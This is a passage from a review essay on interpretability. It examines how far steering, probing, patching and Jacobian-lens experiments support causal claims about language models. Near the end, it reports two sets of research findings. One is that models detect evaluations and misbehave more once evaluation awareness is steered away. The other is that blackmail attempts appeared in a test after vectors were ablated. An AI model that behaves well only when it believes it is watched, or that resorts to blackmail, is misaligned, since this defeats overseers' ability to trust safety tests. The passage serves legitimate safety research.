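"Causal" here refers to which concepts a speaker could change without changing others. Calculating the inner product requires only the word vectors, not interventions on the network or evidence about what generated its training text. The direction of causation is also the reverse of that in causal representation learning, where concepts cause the text that a model reads. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, says the inner product gives directions "a clear causal interpretation", which a reader could easily take as a claim about how the network computes.

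In Llama-2 7B, word pairs lined up with a common direction for all but one of 27 concepts, the relation between a thing and its parts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. Steering also behaved as the theory predicts. After "Long live the", increasing the strength of the gender vector changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" and did not make the model more likely to capitalise "king".

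Part of the steering result follows from the formula. Adding αλ_W raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by α λ_W · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). The average increase over all the word pairs used to compute γ_W is a positive multiple of γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W, which is positive for any direction, including the average of nonsensical pairs. So the experiment shows how alike the pairs are, but provides much less evidence about whether the model has a variable for gender.

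The right angles are weak evidence too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques this work and a follow-up to it, applies the same transformation to other categories. Words for joy were roughly at right angles to words for sadness, although the two are opposites. So were categories made of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and even concepts in a model whose word vectors were random. The transformation pushes word vectors towards right angles, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly at right angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) nonetheless treats values near zero, which indicate near-right angles, as a sign of separability. Large values, such as those Park and colleagues found among related verb forms, are more informative.

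Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theory covers only the last layer, while many steering experiments use the middle ones. Word pairs don't suit every feature either. Researchers have found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it is hard to say what the opposite of the bridge would be.

### How a concept in the text affects a prediction

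Some researchers start with concepts in the world and look for their effect on a model's output. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative. Articles about a controversial politician may also contain harsh adjectives. If the classifier labels these articles as negative, the cause may be the politician's name, the adjectives or both, and comparing articles with and without the name can't show which.

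They write the text as X = g(C₀, C₁, …, ε), where each C is a concept that is present or absent and ε stands for everything else. The effect of a concept on the classifier's average output is then

E[output | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[output | do(C₀ = 0)]

This is a total effect, whichever components carry it.

Measuring a concept's effect directly requires two versions of each text that differ only in that concept. These are easy to make for a sentence like "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", but much harder for an article about a politician. Feder and colleagues therefore train a second version of BERT whose representations lose information about the concept but keep information about others that tend to accompany it. They then compare classifiers built on the two versions of BERT. To test the estimates, they used datasets where they could edit the texts themselves, by deleting adjectives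 or by swapping names and pronouns. In the "biased" datasets, the concept correlates strongly with the correct label. They measure each effect by summing the absolute changes in the class probabilities.

| Concept and dataset | Effect of editing the text | CausaLM's estimate | Texts with the concept against texts without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 |
| Adjectives, biased | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 |
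| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| Gender, biased | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 |
| Race, biased | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 |

CausaLM's estimates are close to the true effect when that effect is large, but can be far off in relative terms when it is small. For race in the balanced data, the true effect is 0.014 and CausaLM's estimate is about three times that. Repeated erasure with linear probes, the technique behind amnesic probing, doesn't protect other concepts. It gave an estimate of 0.591 for the same effect, possibly because it also removed information about those concepts.

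The last column looks worse than it should because it averages the outputs before comparing them, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. The first two columns take the absolute change for each text and then average. The gap between 0.397 and 0.01 therefore doesn't measure how much error a simple comparison makes by confusing one concept with another.

### Whose generating process?

For an image of a ball, the variables that generated the data are fairly clearly the ball's position, its colour and the lighting. For text, such as a film review, there are at least three candidates. The first is the film's quality, a fact about the world that somebody could change by reshooting the film. The second is the opinion of the reviewer, who may love a bad film or praise it sarcastically. The third, if a language model wrote the review, is the model's activations, which a researcher can overwrite.

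"Sentiment" could mean a variable in any of these processes, and recovering one doesn't mean recovering the others. A model trained on sarcastic reviews might track how positive the words are without tracking what the writers thought. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear which concepts generate a text, and that the choice depends on "our model of the world". In the sparse shift experiments, the pairs of texts determine the choice in practice, because the method can recover only what differs between paired texts.

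Joshi and colleagues accept this in *Position*. Since interpretability has no true list of concepts to check against, they suggest asking what a representation allows an interpreter to do. They compare this with two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, researchers can separate sentiment from topic only if they have texts in which one changes without the other. This makes the claim easier to test, but it means giving up the idea that the method finds the one true set of causes.

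### Recovered but unused

Recovering a generating variable perfectly does not establish that the model computes with it. In the toy network, h2 exactly equals the generating variable c but has no effect on the output.

The same problem affects the definition of steering accuracy in the sparse shift experiments. Switching c from 0 to 1 changes the activation by (1, 1, 0), so a successful autoencoder would return that vector, up to scale. If all three output weights were zero, the activations would be the same, so the autoencoder would return the same vector and score perfectly on recovery and steering accuracy, but adding the vector would not change the output. To show an effect, researchers have to look at what the model produces. In one experiment, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues did this by adding a gender vector to Gemma's final layer and counting pronouns in the text that followed prompts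 about, for example, a chief executive. Female pronouns became dominant at a lower strength with their vector than with GemmaScope's. This evidence of control comes from the intervention rather than the identifiability theorem.

A network can also compute with a variable that did not generate its data. In the network that adds three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃ generate the input, but the hidden layer keeps only x₃ and the sum S = x₁ + x₂. Interchange interventions show that the network uses S in its computation, but nobody could recover x₁ from that layer.

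Recovery is a stricter test than decoding. Suppose a second concept s is also 0 or 1, and a component holds c + 0.3·s. A probe can read c from it perfectly by checking whether the value exceeds 0.5, but the component does not recover c, because it also changes with s. In the original toy network there is only one concept, so the two tests give the same answers:

| | Decodes c | Mediates c (natural indirect effect) | Steers the output (effect of adding 1) | Recovers c |
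|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | yes (2) | yes (2) | yes |
| h2 | yes | no (0) | no (0) | yes |
| h3 | no | no (0) | yes (3) | no |

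## Two published claims examined under each meaning

In the toy network, a reader can settle every kind of causal claim by arithmetic. For a published result about a language model, the reader has to work out from the experiments which kind of claim the evidence supports. Both papers examined here use causal language prominently. One, from 2023, is about a direction for truth, and the other, from July 2026, is about the words a model is disposed to say.

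### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models represent the truth of simple statements along a single direction. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and described the best directions they found as "highly causal".

The researchers first looked for the activations that affect the model's answer. They gave the model a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which it had to label TRUE or FALSE. They then patched in activations, one at a time, from a prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. As expected, patching affected the answer at the city's name and just before the answer, but it also did so at the statement's last word and full stop. This is mediation in Pearl's sense, because each patched value comes from a changed input.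 The experiment doesn't show which direction within those activations carries the effect.

Marks and Tegmark found a direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of false statements from the average at the end of true ones. As a probe, this direction transferred to new subjects. When they computed it from comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y"), it classified statements about Spanish words with 97 per cent accuracy in both the 13B and the 70B model. When they computed it from statements about cities and their negations, it correctly classified 96 and 99 per cent of negated statements about Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with classifiers given only the wording, which scored 49 and 50 per cent, so surface wording doesn't explain the transfer.

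The probes might still have detected how likely a text is. However, negated statements can be likely but false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Across the negated Spanish statements, truth correlated at −0.89 with the probability the model gave the text. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text with no factual content, and on datasets of this kind those probes classified statements as true or false worse than chance. Likelihood therefore doesn't explain why the original probes can decode truth.

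### What adding the truth direction did

In the main intervention, the researchers gave the models statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'goat'". They added the direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the score for false statements is

(D(false, vector added) − D(false)) ÷ (D(true) − D(false))

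A score of 0 means no effect. A score of 1 means the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The score for true statements works the same way in reverse.

| Source of the vector | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Average difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
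| Cities and negations | Average difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | Average difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Average difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Average difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark call this score a "normalized indirect effect", but it measures the effect of steering. A natural indirect effect would use the activation's value on a changed input, for instance after "meat" replaces "goat". Marks and Tegmark instead use h(x) + θ, where θ is the same for every statement and comes from statements about a different topic.

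In the toy network, when c = 0, adding ⅔ to h3 gives an output of 2, the same as when c = 1, so the normalised score is 1 even though the natural indirect effect through h3 is 0. An average difference computed on the same inputs would not include h3, because h3 doesn't vary across them. A vector taken from another subject lacks this safeguard, because sentences about cities may vary along directions in which sentences about Spanish words don't.

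The results are good evidence for steering, since a vector from one subject changed the model's verdicts on another. They are weaker evidence that the vector works through a representation of truth. The vector from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 for the vector from cities, even though the probe from that text is poor at telling true statements from false ones. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on the affirmative Spanish statements in this test, so a vector for either could produce the effect.

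The table also shows that more accurate detection does not guarantee stronger control. The probe trained on both kinds of number comparison classified the Spanish statements more accurately than the probe trained on "larger than" alone, but its vector had a much smaller effect in the 13B model.

Marks and Tegmark favor average differences over logistic regression, but some of logistic regression's disadvantage may come from a shorter vector rather than a worse direction. They scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. If δ is the difference between the averages and w is the probe's unit direction, the scaled vector is (δ · w)w, which is shorter than δ unless the two point the same way.

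### Truth or association

Later work has found that how well the direction transfers depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. But its AUC on their negations was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked false statements above true ones. It transferred well to negations in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions separating true from false for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite at first, then orthogonal, and finally aligned in later layers.

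One explanation is that early layers represent whether a city and a country belong together, and later layers combine this with "not". *Represented but misread* (2026) reports evidence for this in base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Probes decoded the truth of every negated statement. The models' own answers separated true from false much less well, with a d′ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. The maximum is 4.54, 0 means no separation, and a negative value means that the model tended to get the answers backwards. A probe trained on simple statements also had the wrong sign on the negations. Fine-tuning corrected the answers while the decoding scores stayed at their maximum, much as changing the toy network's output weights doesn't change any probe's score. The study didn't test whether the wrong answers followed the association direction statement by statement.

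Probes also transfer only partially to conversations. According to *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but less well on other formats. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truth and lies improved their performance considerably.

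As for causal representation, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from related properties such as "commonly believed". This is the identifiability problem from the previous section. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way a truth direction could arise. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements appeared with other true ones, and false with false. The model learned to separate the two kinds because this helped it predict what came next. In such data, the variable behind the text may be the reliability of its source rather than the truth of each statement.

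Marks and Tegmark's interventions also don't test causal abstraction. To find out whether the direction does the job of a truth variable, researchers could patch along it, at the full stop, from an affirmative statement into a negated one. Truth and association then predict different verdicts:

| Base statement | Source statement | Verdict if the direction carries truth | Verdict if it carries association |
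|---|---|---|---|
| 'carne' does not mean 'meat' | 'carne' means 'meat' | TRUE | FALSE |
| 'carne' does not mean 'goat' | 'carne' means 'meat' | TRUE | FALSE |

If the direction represents truth, the source supplies "true" in both rows. If it represents association, the source supplies "these words belong together", which the "not" in the base statement turns into FALSE. Because the patched values come from real inputs, the result would also be a natural indirect effect through the direction. Patching the whole activation as well would help rule out the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

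### The words a model is disposed to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim, mainly about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that language models have a set of internal representations that play a role similar to the brain's global workspace. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, proposes that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once.

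They find these with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they compute how a small change in an activation would change the final activations at the same and later positions, average this over a thousand prompts, and convert the average into word scores. This gives each token in the vocabulary one vector. The vector for "spider" is the direction in which a small push most raises the score of "spider", on average, at the same or later positions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes this vector as the steepest steering direction to a first approximation. The J-space is the set of sums of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights.

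So the lens's definition includes control but not mediation. In the toy network, its vector would be the gradient, (2, 0, 3). It correctly leaves out h2, but its largest entry is for h3, which no input activates. That entry doesn't affect the result when the vector is used to read an ordinary activation, because h3 is 0 there. But when the vector is added to an activation, most of the effect comes through h3.

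The main intervention swaps two words. If an activation h has coordinates c_s and c_t along the vectors for the source and target words, v_s and v_t, exchanging the coordinates gives

h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

Swapping the two coordinates is steering along v_t − v_s, with a strength that depends on the activation. If the coordinates are equal, the swap does nothing, and if the target coordinate is larger, the swap pushes the activation towards the source word instead. A successful swap therefore shows that the model's own activation extends along these vectors, which adding a fixed vector can't show. But the new value doesn't come from a run on another prompt.

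| Experiment | Result | Sense it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the item the model has silently chosen, such as soccer for rugby | The new item is among the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials | Steering |
| Swap the unspoken middle step of a two-step question | The new answer comes first in 54% of trials (Haiku 4.5) or 70% (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | Steering, and partly causal abstraction |
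| Make the same swap in prompts that use a concept in different ways | The predicted answer comes first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength | Partly causal abstraction |
| Swap the language of a passage, such as Spanish for French | Answers about the language change on nearly every trial, but continuations of the passage hardly change | Steering of some uses but not others |
| Remove vectors for words such as "fake" in a blackmail test | Blackmail attempts rise from 0 to 13 of 180 | Steering |

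In the second experiment, one prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the middle step to compute the answer.

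The third experiment resembles an interchange intervention. If an algorithm has a variable for the country, replacing France with China should change the capital, language and continent accordingly. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. This is far above chance, since the predicted word has to outrank every other word in the vocabulary, but it is not close to a complete match. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the vectors for number words don't match its representation of numbers.

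The language experiment separates detection from use within a single model. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often across all the tasks. After the swap, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but went on writing in Spanish. These results come from eight passages.

### Whether the J-space mediates reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues write that the J-space "mediates internal reasoning" and test whether its contents are "causally load-bearing". Their strongest support for mediation comes from vectors they derived without the lens. For each of 90 two-step questions, they built a vector for the middle step from differences in average activations and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials,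 compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their ordinary values, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6 per cent of trials.

The last step is a mediation test like those in Cheng and colleagues' study of steering, with the inserted vector as the cause. Most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space. The test doesn't measure how much of the effect of changing the *prompt* also passes through it.

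The contrast between the two parts is partly expected. The J-space consists of directions that strongly affect word scores, so removing them from a vector should remove most of its influence on the model's reports. Gao and colleagues found much the same for answer letters. The two-step result is more informative because the answer ("6") differs from the swapped-in word ("ant").

Ablation adds evidence of necessity. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. General damage to the model is therefore an unlikely explanation. Ablation also harmed performance on mathematics problems less when the model could write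 out its steps.

Other groups have reproduced some of these findings. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that swaps across different uses of a concept succeeded in 42 per cent of 192 trials on a Qwen model, compared with 40 per cent in the original work. Swaps for two-step questions succeeded 52 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He describes this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. He finds the evidence for a working memory convincing, though on some prompts swapping the middle step worked about as well as swapping the answer.

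Nanda is less convinced by the blackmail experiment. Removing the vectors reduced how often the model said the scenario was a test, from 71 to 3 per cent. He points out that the removal may only have stopped the model from writing certain words, and that their absence would then affect the rest of its reasoning. He still expects some real effect. The experiment shows that removing the vectors changes behaviour, but it doesn't separate the effect of an unstated belief about being tested from the effect of the missing words.

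*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) found a sharper limit when it tested whether the J-space holds relations between concepts, such as who did what to whom. Intervening on the J-space did not change which role the model assigned to which concept. Pushing along the same directions had a narrow effect on what the model said about roles, in two of three models. Those directions therefore give some control over reports about roles without carrying the role assignments themselves.

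The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* attacks the J-space as an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and the swaps don't measure it.

None of these experiments tests causal representation. Gurnee and colleagues note that there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so an activation has no unique description as a combination of them. Limiting the combination to a few vectors narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee that the result matches the variables that generated the text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions along which small disturbances grow consistently, which depends on the network's later computation. Changing the toy network's output weights would change the J-lens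 vector even if the data stayed the same.

The next stronger claim is that the J-space mediates ordinary reasoning in Pearl's sense. Gurnee and colleagues come close to testing this in an example where the model must repeat or switch its last choice, depending on whether the outcome made it "happy" or "sad". Swapping the strategy vectors between the two prompts reversed both choices. A fuller test would use many matched questions, such as how many legs the animal that "spins webs" or "makes honey" has. Researchers would record the J-space part of the activations on the honey prompt, insert it into the run on the webs prompt, and measure how far the answer moves from 8 towards 6. They would then run the honey prompt with the J-space part held at its values from the webs prompt. If the answer were still 6, the model could reach it by a route outside the J-space.

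## How the word "causal" misleads readers, and more exact wording

Marks and Tegmark called their truth direction "highly causal", and Gurnee and colleagues wrote that the J-space "mediates internal reasoning". In both cases, the experiments supported a narrower claim than readers might infer from the wording. To find out how common this is, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers dated 2021 to 2026, comparing the wording of each claim with the method behind it.

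### Comparing verbs with methods

They used Pearl's three rungs as a common scale. They placed each method on the rung of the strongest evidence it can provide, and each claim on the rung its wording implies.

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing, looking at attention patterns, recording which texts activate a feature | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
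| 2. Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering, interchange interventions | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Necessity tests, proofs of uniqueness, tests of whether a proposed mechanism fully explains a behaviour | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

The score for a claim is

gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

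If researchers train a probe and report that the model "encodes" grammatical number, the gap is 2. If they patch some attention heads and report that they have found "the circuit", the gap is 1.

One claim had no empirical method to score. Of the other 185, 86 used wording no stronger than their method supports, 76 went one rung beyond it and 23 went two. So 53.5 per cent of the claims were worded too strongly, with a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 63. The rate was 53.3 per cent in abstracts and 52.9 per cent elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the overstatement. In 12 cases the gap came only from the word "the" or from a conventional verb. Counting those 12 as harmless lowers the rate to 47.0 per cent.

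Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, picked out the claims and assigned the rungs according to a codebook. The researchers defined the rungs, reviewed worked examples and arranged checks of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84 per cent needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all 186 claims independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.66 for the methods, 0.56 for the wording and 0.56 for the gaps. Agreement on the wording fell short of the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. All seven models chose the same rung for the wording in only 34 per cent of cases.

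The gap rate therefore depends heavily on which model annotates the claims, ranging from 34.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6 per cent for Mistral Large. That range is wider than the published interval, which accounts for the choice of papers but not of annotator. When Opus 4.5 repeated the work with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in only 41.9 per cent of claims. The average across the seven models is 51 per cent, so "about half" is a fair summary, and decimal places add little.

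Joshi and colleagues warn that the study measures how a reader could take the wording, not what the authors meant or whether their findings are sound, so the gap rate isn't evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm counts as a gap, although several groups have replicated its results. Hedging doesn't lower the score. "May encode" counts the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" in an abstract counts the same even if the discussion admits that other circuits may exist.

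### Is "encodes" a counterfactual claim?

Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" and "represents" on the top rung because they reason that a model encodes a concept only if the concept plays a causal role in its computation. They acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". Their own checklist for authors contradicts the top-rung placement by putting "X encodes Y" under association.

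A probing paper that uses "encodes" has no gap under the checklist but the largest possible gap under the codebook. If all 23 two-rung gaps came from such verbs, recoding them would lower the overall rate to 41 per cent, and some of the one-rung gaps would disappear too.

Even on the stronger reading, that the model uses the information, "encodes" belongs on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder (intervention), not the top one (counterfactuals). A counterfactual claim is about whether the output of one particular run would have been different, and "the model encodes sentiment in layer 6" isn't about any particular run. Researchers can test the claim by intervening on many inputs. Joshi and colleagues recommend such a test elsewhere in their paper for anyone who wants to go from "decodable" to "encoded".

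The phrase "the circuit" misleads differently, by suggesting that no other circuit would work. Moving up a rung doesn't show that, as the OR gate example demonstrated. Joshi and colleagues say in their appendix that this is a failure to rule out alternatives, not a mismatch of rungs, yet the codebook scores it as a one-rung gap.

The scale also misses some errors. Steering and "mediates" are both on the middle rung, so a paper that adds a vector and calls the direction a mediator has no gap. In the toy network, calling h3 a mediator would be wrong because no input changes it. The pilot study's gap count probably includes some harmless conventions and leaves out some real mistakes.

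### Common slips

When a paper shows that adding a vector changes the output, a reader may conclude that the model normally uses that vector to produce that output. A reader who concluded this about h3 might monitor it to find out when the network has detected c, but the monitor would read 0 on every input.

Calling a component "the mechanism" instead of "a mediator" adds the claim that no other component does the same job. A developer who believed this about one input to an OR gate would expect removing that input to stop the behaviour, but the other input would keep it going. "Mechanism" also implies a fuller explanation, since Mueller and colleagues note that in the literature on causality, a mechanism is the whole chain from a cause to its effect. A mediator is one link in that chain, and finding it doesn't explain how the model's input sets its value or how later layers use it.

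Readers who take "steers honesty" to mean "represents honesty" may try to use the vector as a lie detector. Joshi and colleagues point out that the label depends on which texts researchers contrasted, and that honesty and formality may be indistinguishable if they occur together in those texts. Suppose honesty and formality each take the value 0 or 1 and lie along separate axes. If all the honest texts are formal and all the dishonest ones are casual, the average difference is (1, 1). Adding this vector may well make the model more honest. But a casual truth, (1, 0), and a formal lie, (0, 1), lie equally far along it, so the detector gives them the same score.

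In causal representation learning, showing that a coordinate recovers a variable that generated the text does not show that the model uses that variable. A developer could easily confuse the two and edit the coordinate to change the output, but the output wouldn't change if the coordinate were like h2 in the toy network. Joshi and colleagues give the same warning about sparse shift autoencoders.

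All these errors get worse when a paper leaves out the conditions of the experiment. "Ablating these heads lowers accuracy on 200 English sentences about cities" easily becomes "these heads store geographical knowledge". The pilot study found that authors often generalized this way from one set of prompts.

### A steering method described as a causal framework

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Deng, Ju and colleagues study six models that take both images and text. They call their method "a causal framework based on activation steering", which is accurate because steering is an intervention. The problem is that they also use the results to say how and where the models encode concepts.

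For each concept, they made a steering vector in the usual way from 100 pairs of images with and without it. They added the vector at one layer at a time and recorded three effects on the output. For each effect, they calculated how evenly it was spread across the layers, on a scale where values near 0 mean a few layers and 1 means all layers equally. The averages over the six models were:

| Effect of adding the vector | Entities, such as "cat" | Abstract concepts, such as "justice" |
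|---|---|---|
| The model names the concept | 0.071 | 0.429 |
| The text is closer in meaning to the concept | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| The concept's internal score rises | 0.932 | 0.942 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that knowledge of entities is "distinctively localized" while abstract concepts are "globally distributed". Only the top row shows a large difference between the two. Both kinds of concept respond almost equally at every layer by the internal score, and at very few layers by similarity of meaning. Whether entities look localised therefore depends on the output measure.

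Inferring where a model stores information from where steering works would be doubtful even if all three measures agreed. Hase and colleagues' editing experiments suggest that the best place to intervene isn't necessarily where the model stores the information. The evidence supports the more modest claim that a vector for an entity makes these models name it when added at a few layers, whereas a vector for an abstract concept works less often but over a wider range of layers.

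The paper also calls greater depth "indispensable" for encoding abstract concepts. In two families of models, the effect on naming was spread more evenly in the larger model. But larger models differ from smaller ones in more than depth, and in one family, Qwen3-VL, the highest success rate for abstract concepts fell with size, from 17.4 to 16.0 per cent. To show that depth is indispensable, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the model and its training as similar as possible.

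### Steering as safety evidence

Such wording matters in practice when a developer uses steering to judge whether a model is safe. Developers report how they tested a new model in a published document called a system card. One problem they face is evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests would get a good report and then behave differently in use.

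Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) devotes about twelve pages to experiments in "inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness", which *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises. As training went on, the model became more aware of evaluations, and sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often. The researchers steered along such features, and along vectors from pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as fictional or real. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose.

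*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but was roughly 8 per cent after the researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness. Nanda and colleagues say this revealed that the model did show "misalignment", a word they put in quotation marks.

Using the word "revealed" assumes that steering removed the model's recognition of the test and changed nothing else. But the vector may have changed something else that affects behaviour. For instance, suppressing a feature that responds to AI safety might make a model less careful whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The increase from 0 to 8 per cent is compatible with both explanations.

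Several further measurements can help to separate them. The usual control is to add random vectors of equal length. A more demanding one is to add a vector that changes how careful the model is but not whether it recognises tests. Experimenters can also rewrite the tests to look like ordinary use and see whether the same misbehaviour appears without steering. They can also steer on prompts that the model already treats as real use. If the vector works only by stopping the model from treating prompts as tests, it should have little effect there.

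Anthropic ran this kind of experiment again for the February 2026 system card of Claude Opus 4.6. *Avoiding Steering Awareness by Optimizing Steering* quotes the card's summary that "inhibiting evaluation awareness representations led to modest increases" in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. The phrase "evaluation awareness representations" implies that the vectors represent evaluation awareness. "Subtracting these vectors led to modest increases" would have reported the same result without that assumption.

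The difference matters here because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports analyses suggesting that this model often can. Vectors that only stopped it from mentioning tests would leave that recognition in place. Nanda raised a similar objection to the blackmail experiment with the J-space. *Avoiding Steering Awareness by Optimizing Steering* adds that a model may notice the steering, and that nobody can tell whether this affected the results. If anything, noticing the steering gives the model a new reason to suspect a test.

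Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) used linear probes to find directions for test awareness in several open models, then steered the models towards and away from it. Steering changed how safely the models behaved, but the size and direction of the change differed between models.

A developer can draw some conclusions from these experiments without knowing what the vector represents. If misbehaviour increases under steering, a score of 0 per cent on the unsteered test is no longer reassuring. But the 8 per cent rate under steering is not an estimate of how often the model will misbehave in use, because users don't run it with the vector subtracted. If misbehaviour doesn't increase, that is evidence of safety only if steering removed the model's recognition of the test, including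 any that didn't appear in its output.

Developers still use internal evidence of this general kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls the model Anthropic's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. It puts "white-box analyses of model internals" in the section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, so their role is to help readers judge how far to trust the behavioural results. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique from June 2026, argues that the card for the previous Opus model underestimated evaluation awareness. The critique claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

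### Is successful control enough?

Nanda and colleagues would object that much of this concern about wording is irrelevant. They announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped seeking a complete account of how networks compute. The team now works on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger safety goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers believe they had moved closer to that goal. They recommend trying simple methods first, including prompting, probing and steering, and using more complicated ones only when these fail.

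The team's own experience is the best argument for this. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations, but it was never clear what a better score meant. They learned much more from practical tests. For example, their prediction that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. A debate about whether the features were "really" the model's concepts might not have exposed that mistake. Their leading example of success is the test of evaluation awareness, in which they used a simple vector to show that an important safety test had stopped working.

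Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They cite the poor performance of sparse autoencoder classifiers on new data as an example, since the training data hadn't determined which features should carry over. Both sides therefore point to much the same kind of failure, but Nanda and colleagues take it as proof that practical tests work, while Joshi and colleagues take it as proof that researchers need to know why a method works before relying on it elsewhere. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, also notes that Nanda and colleagues don't explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal.

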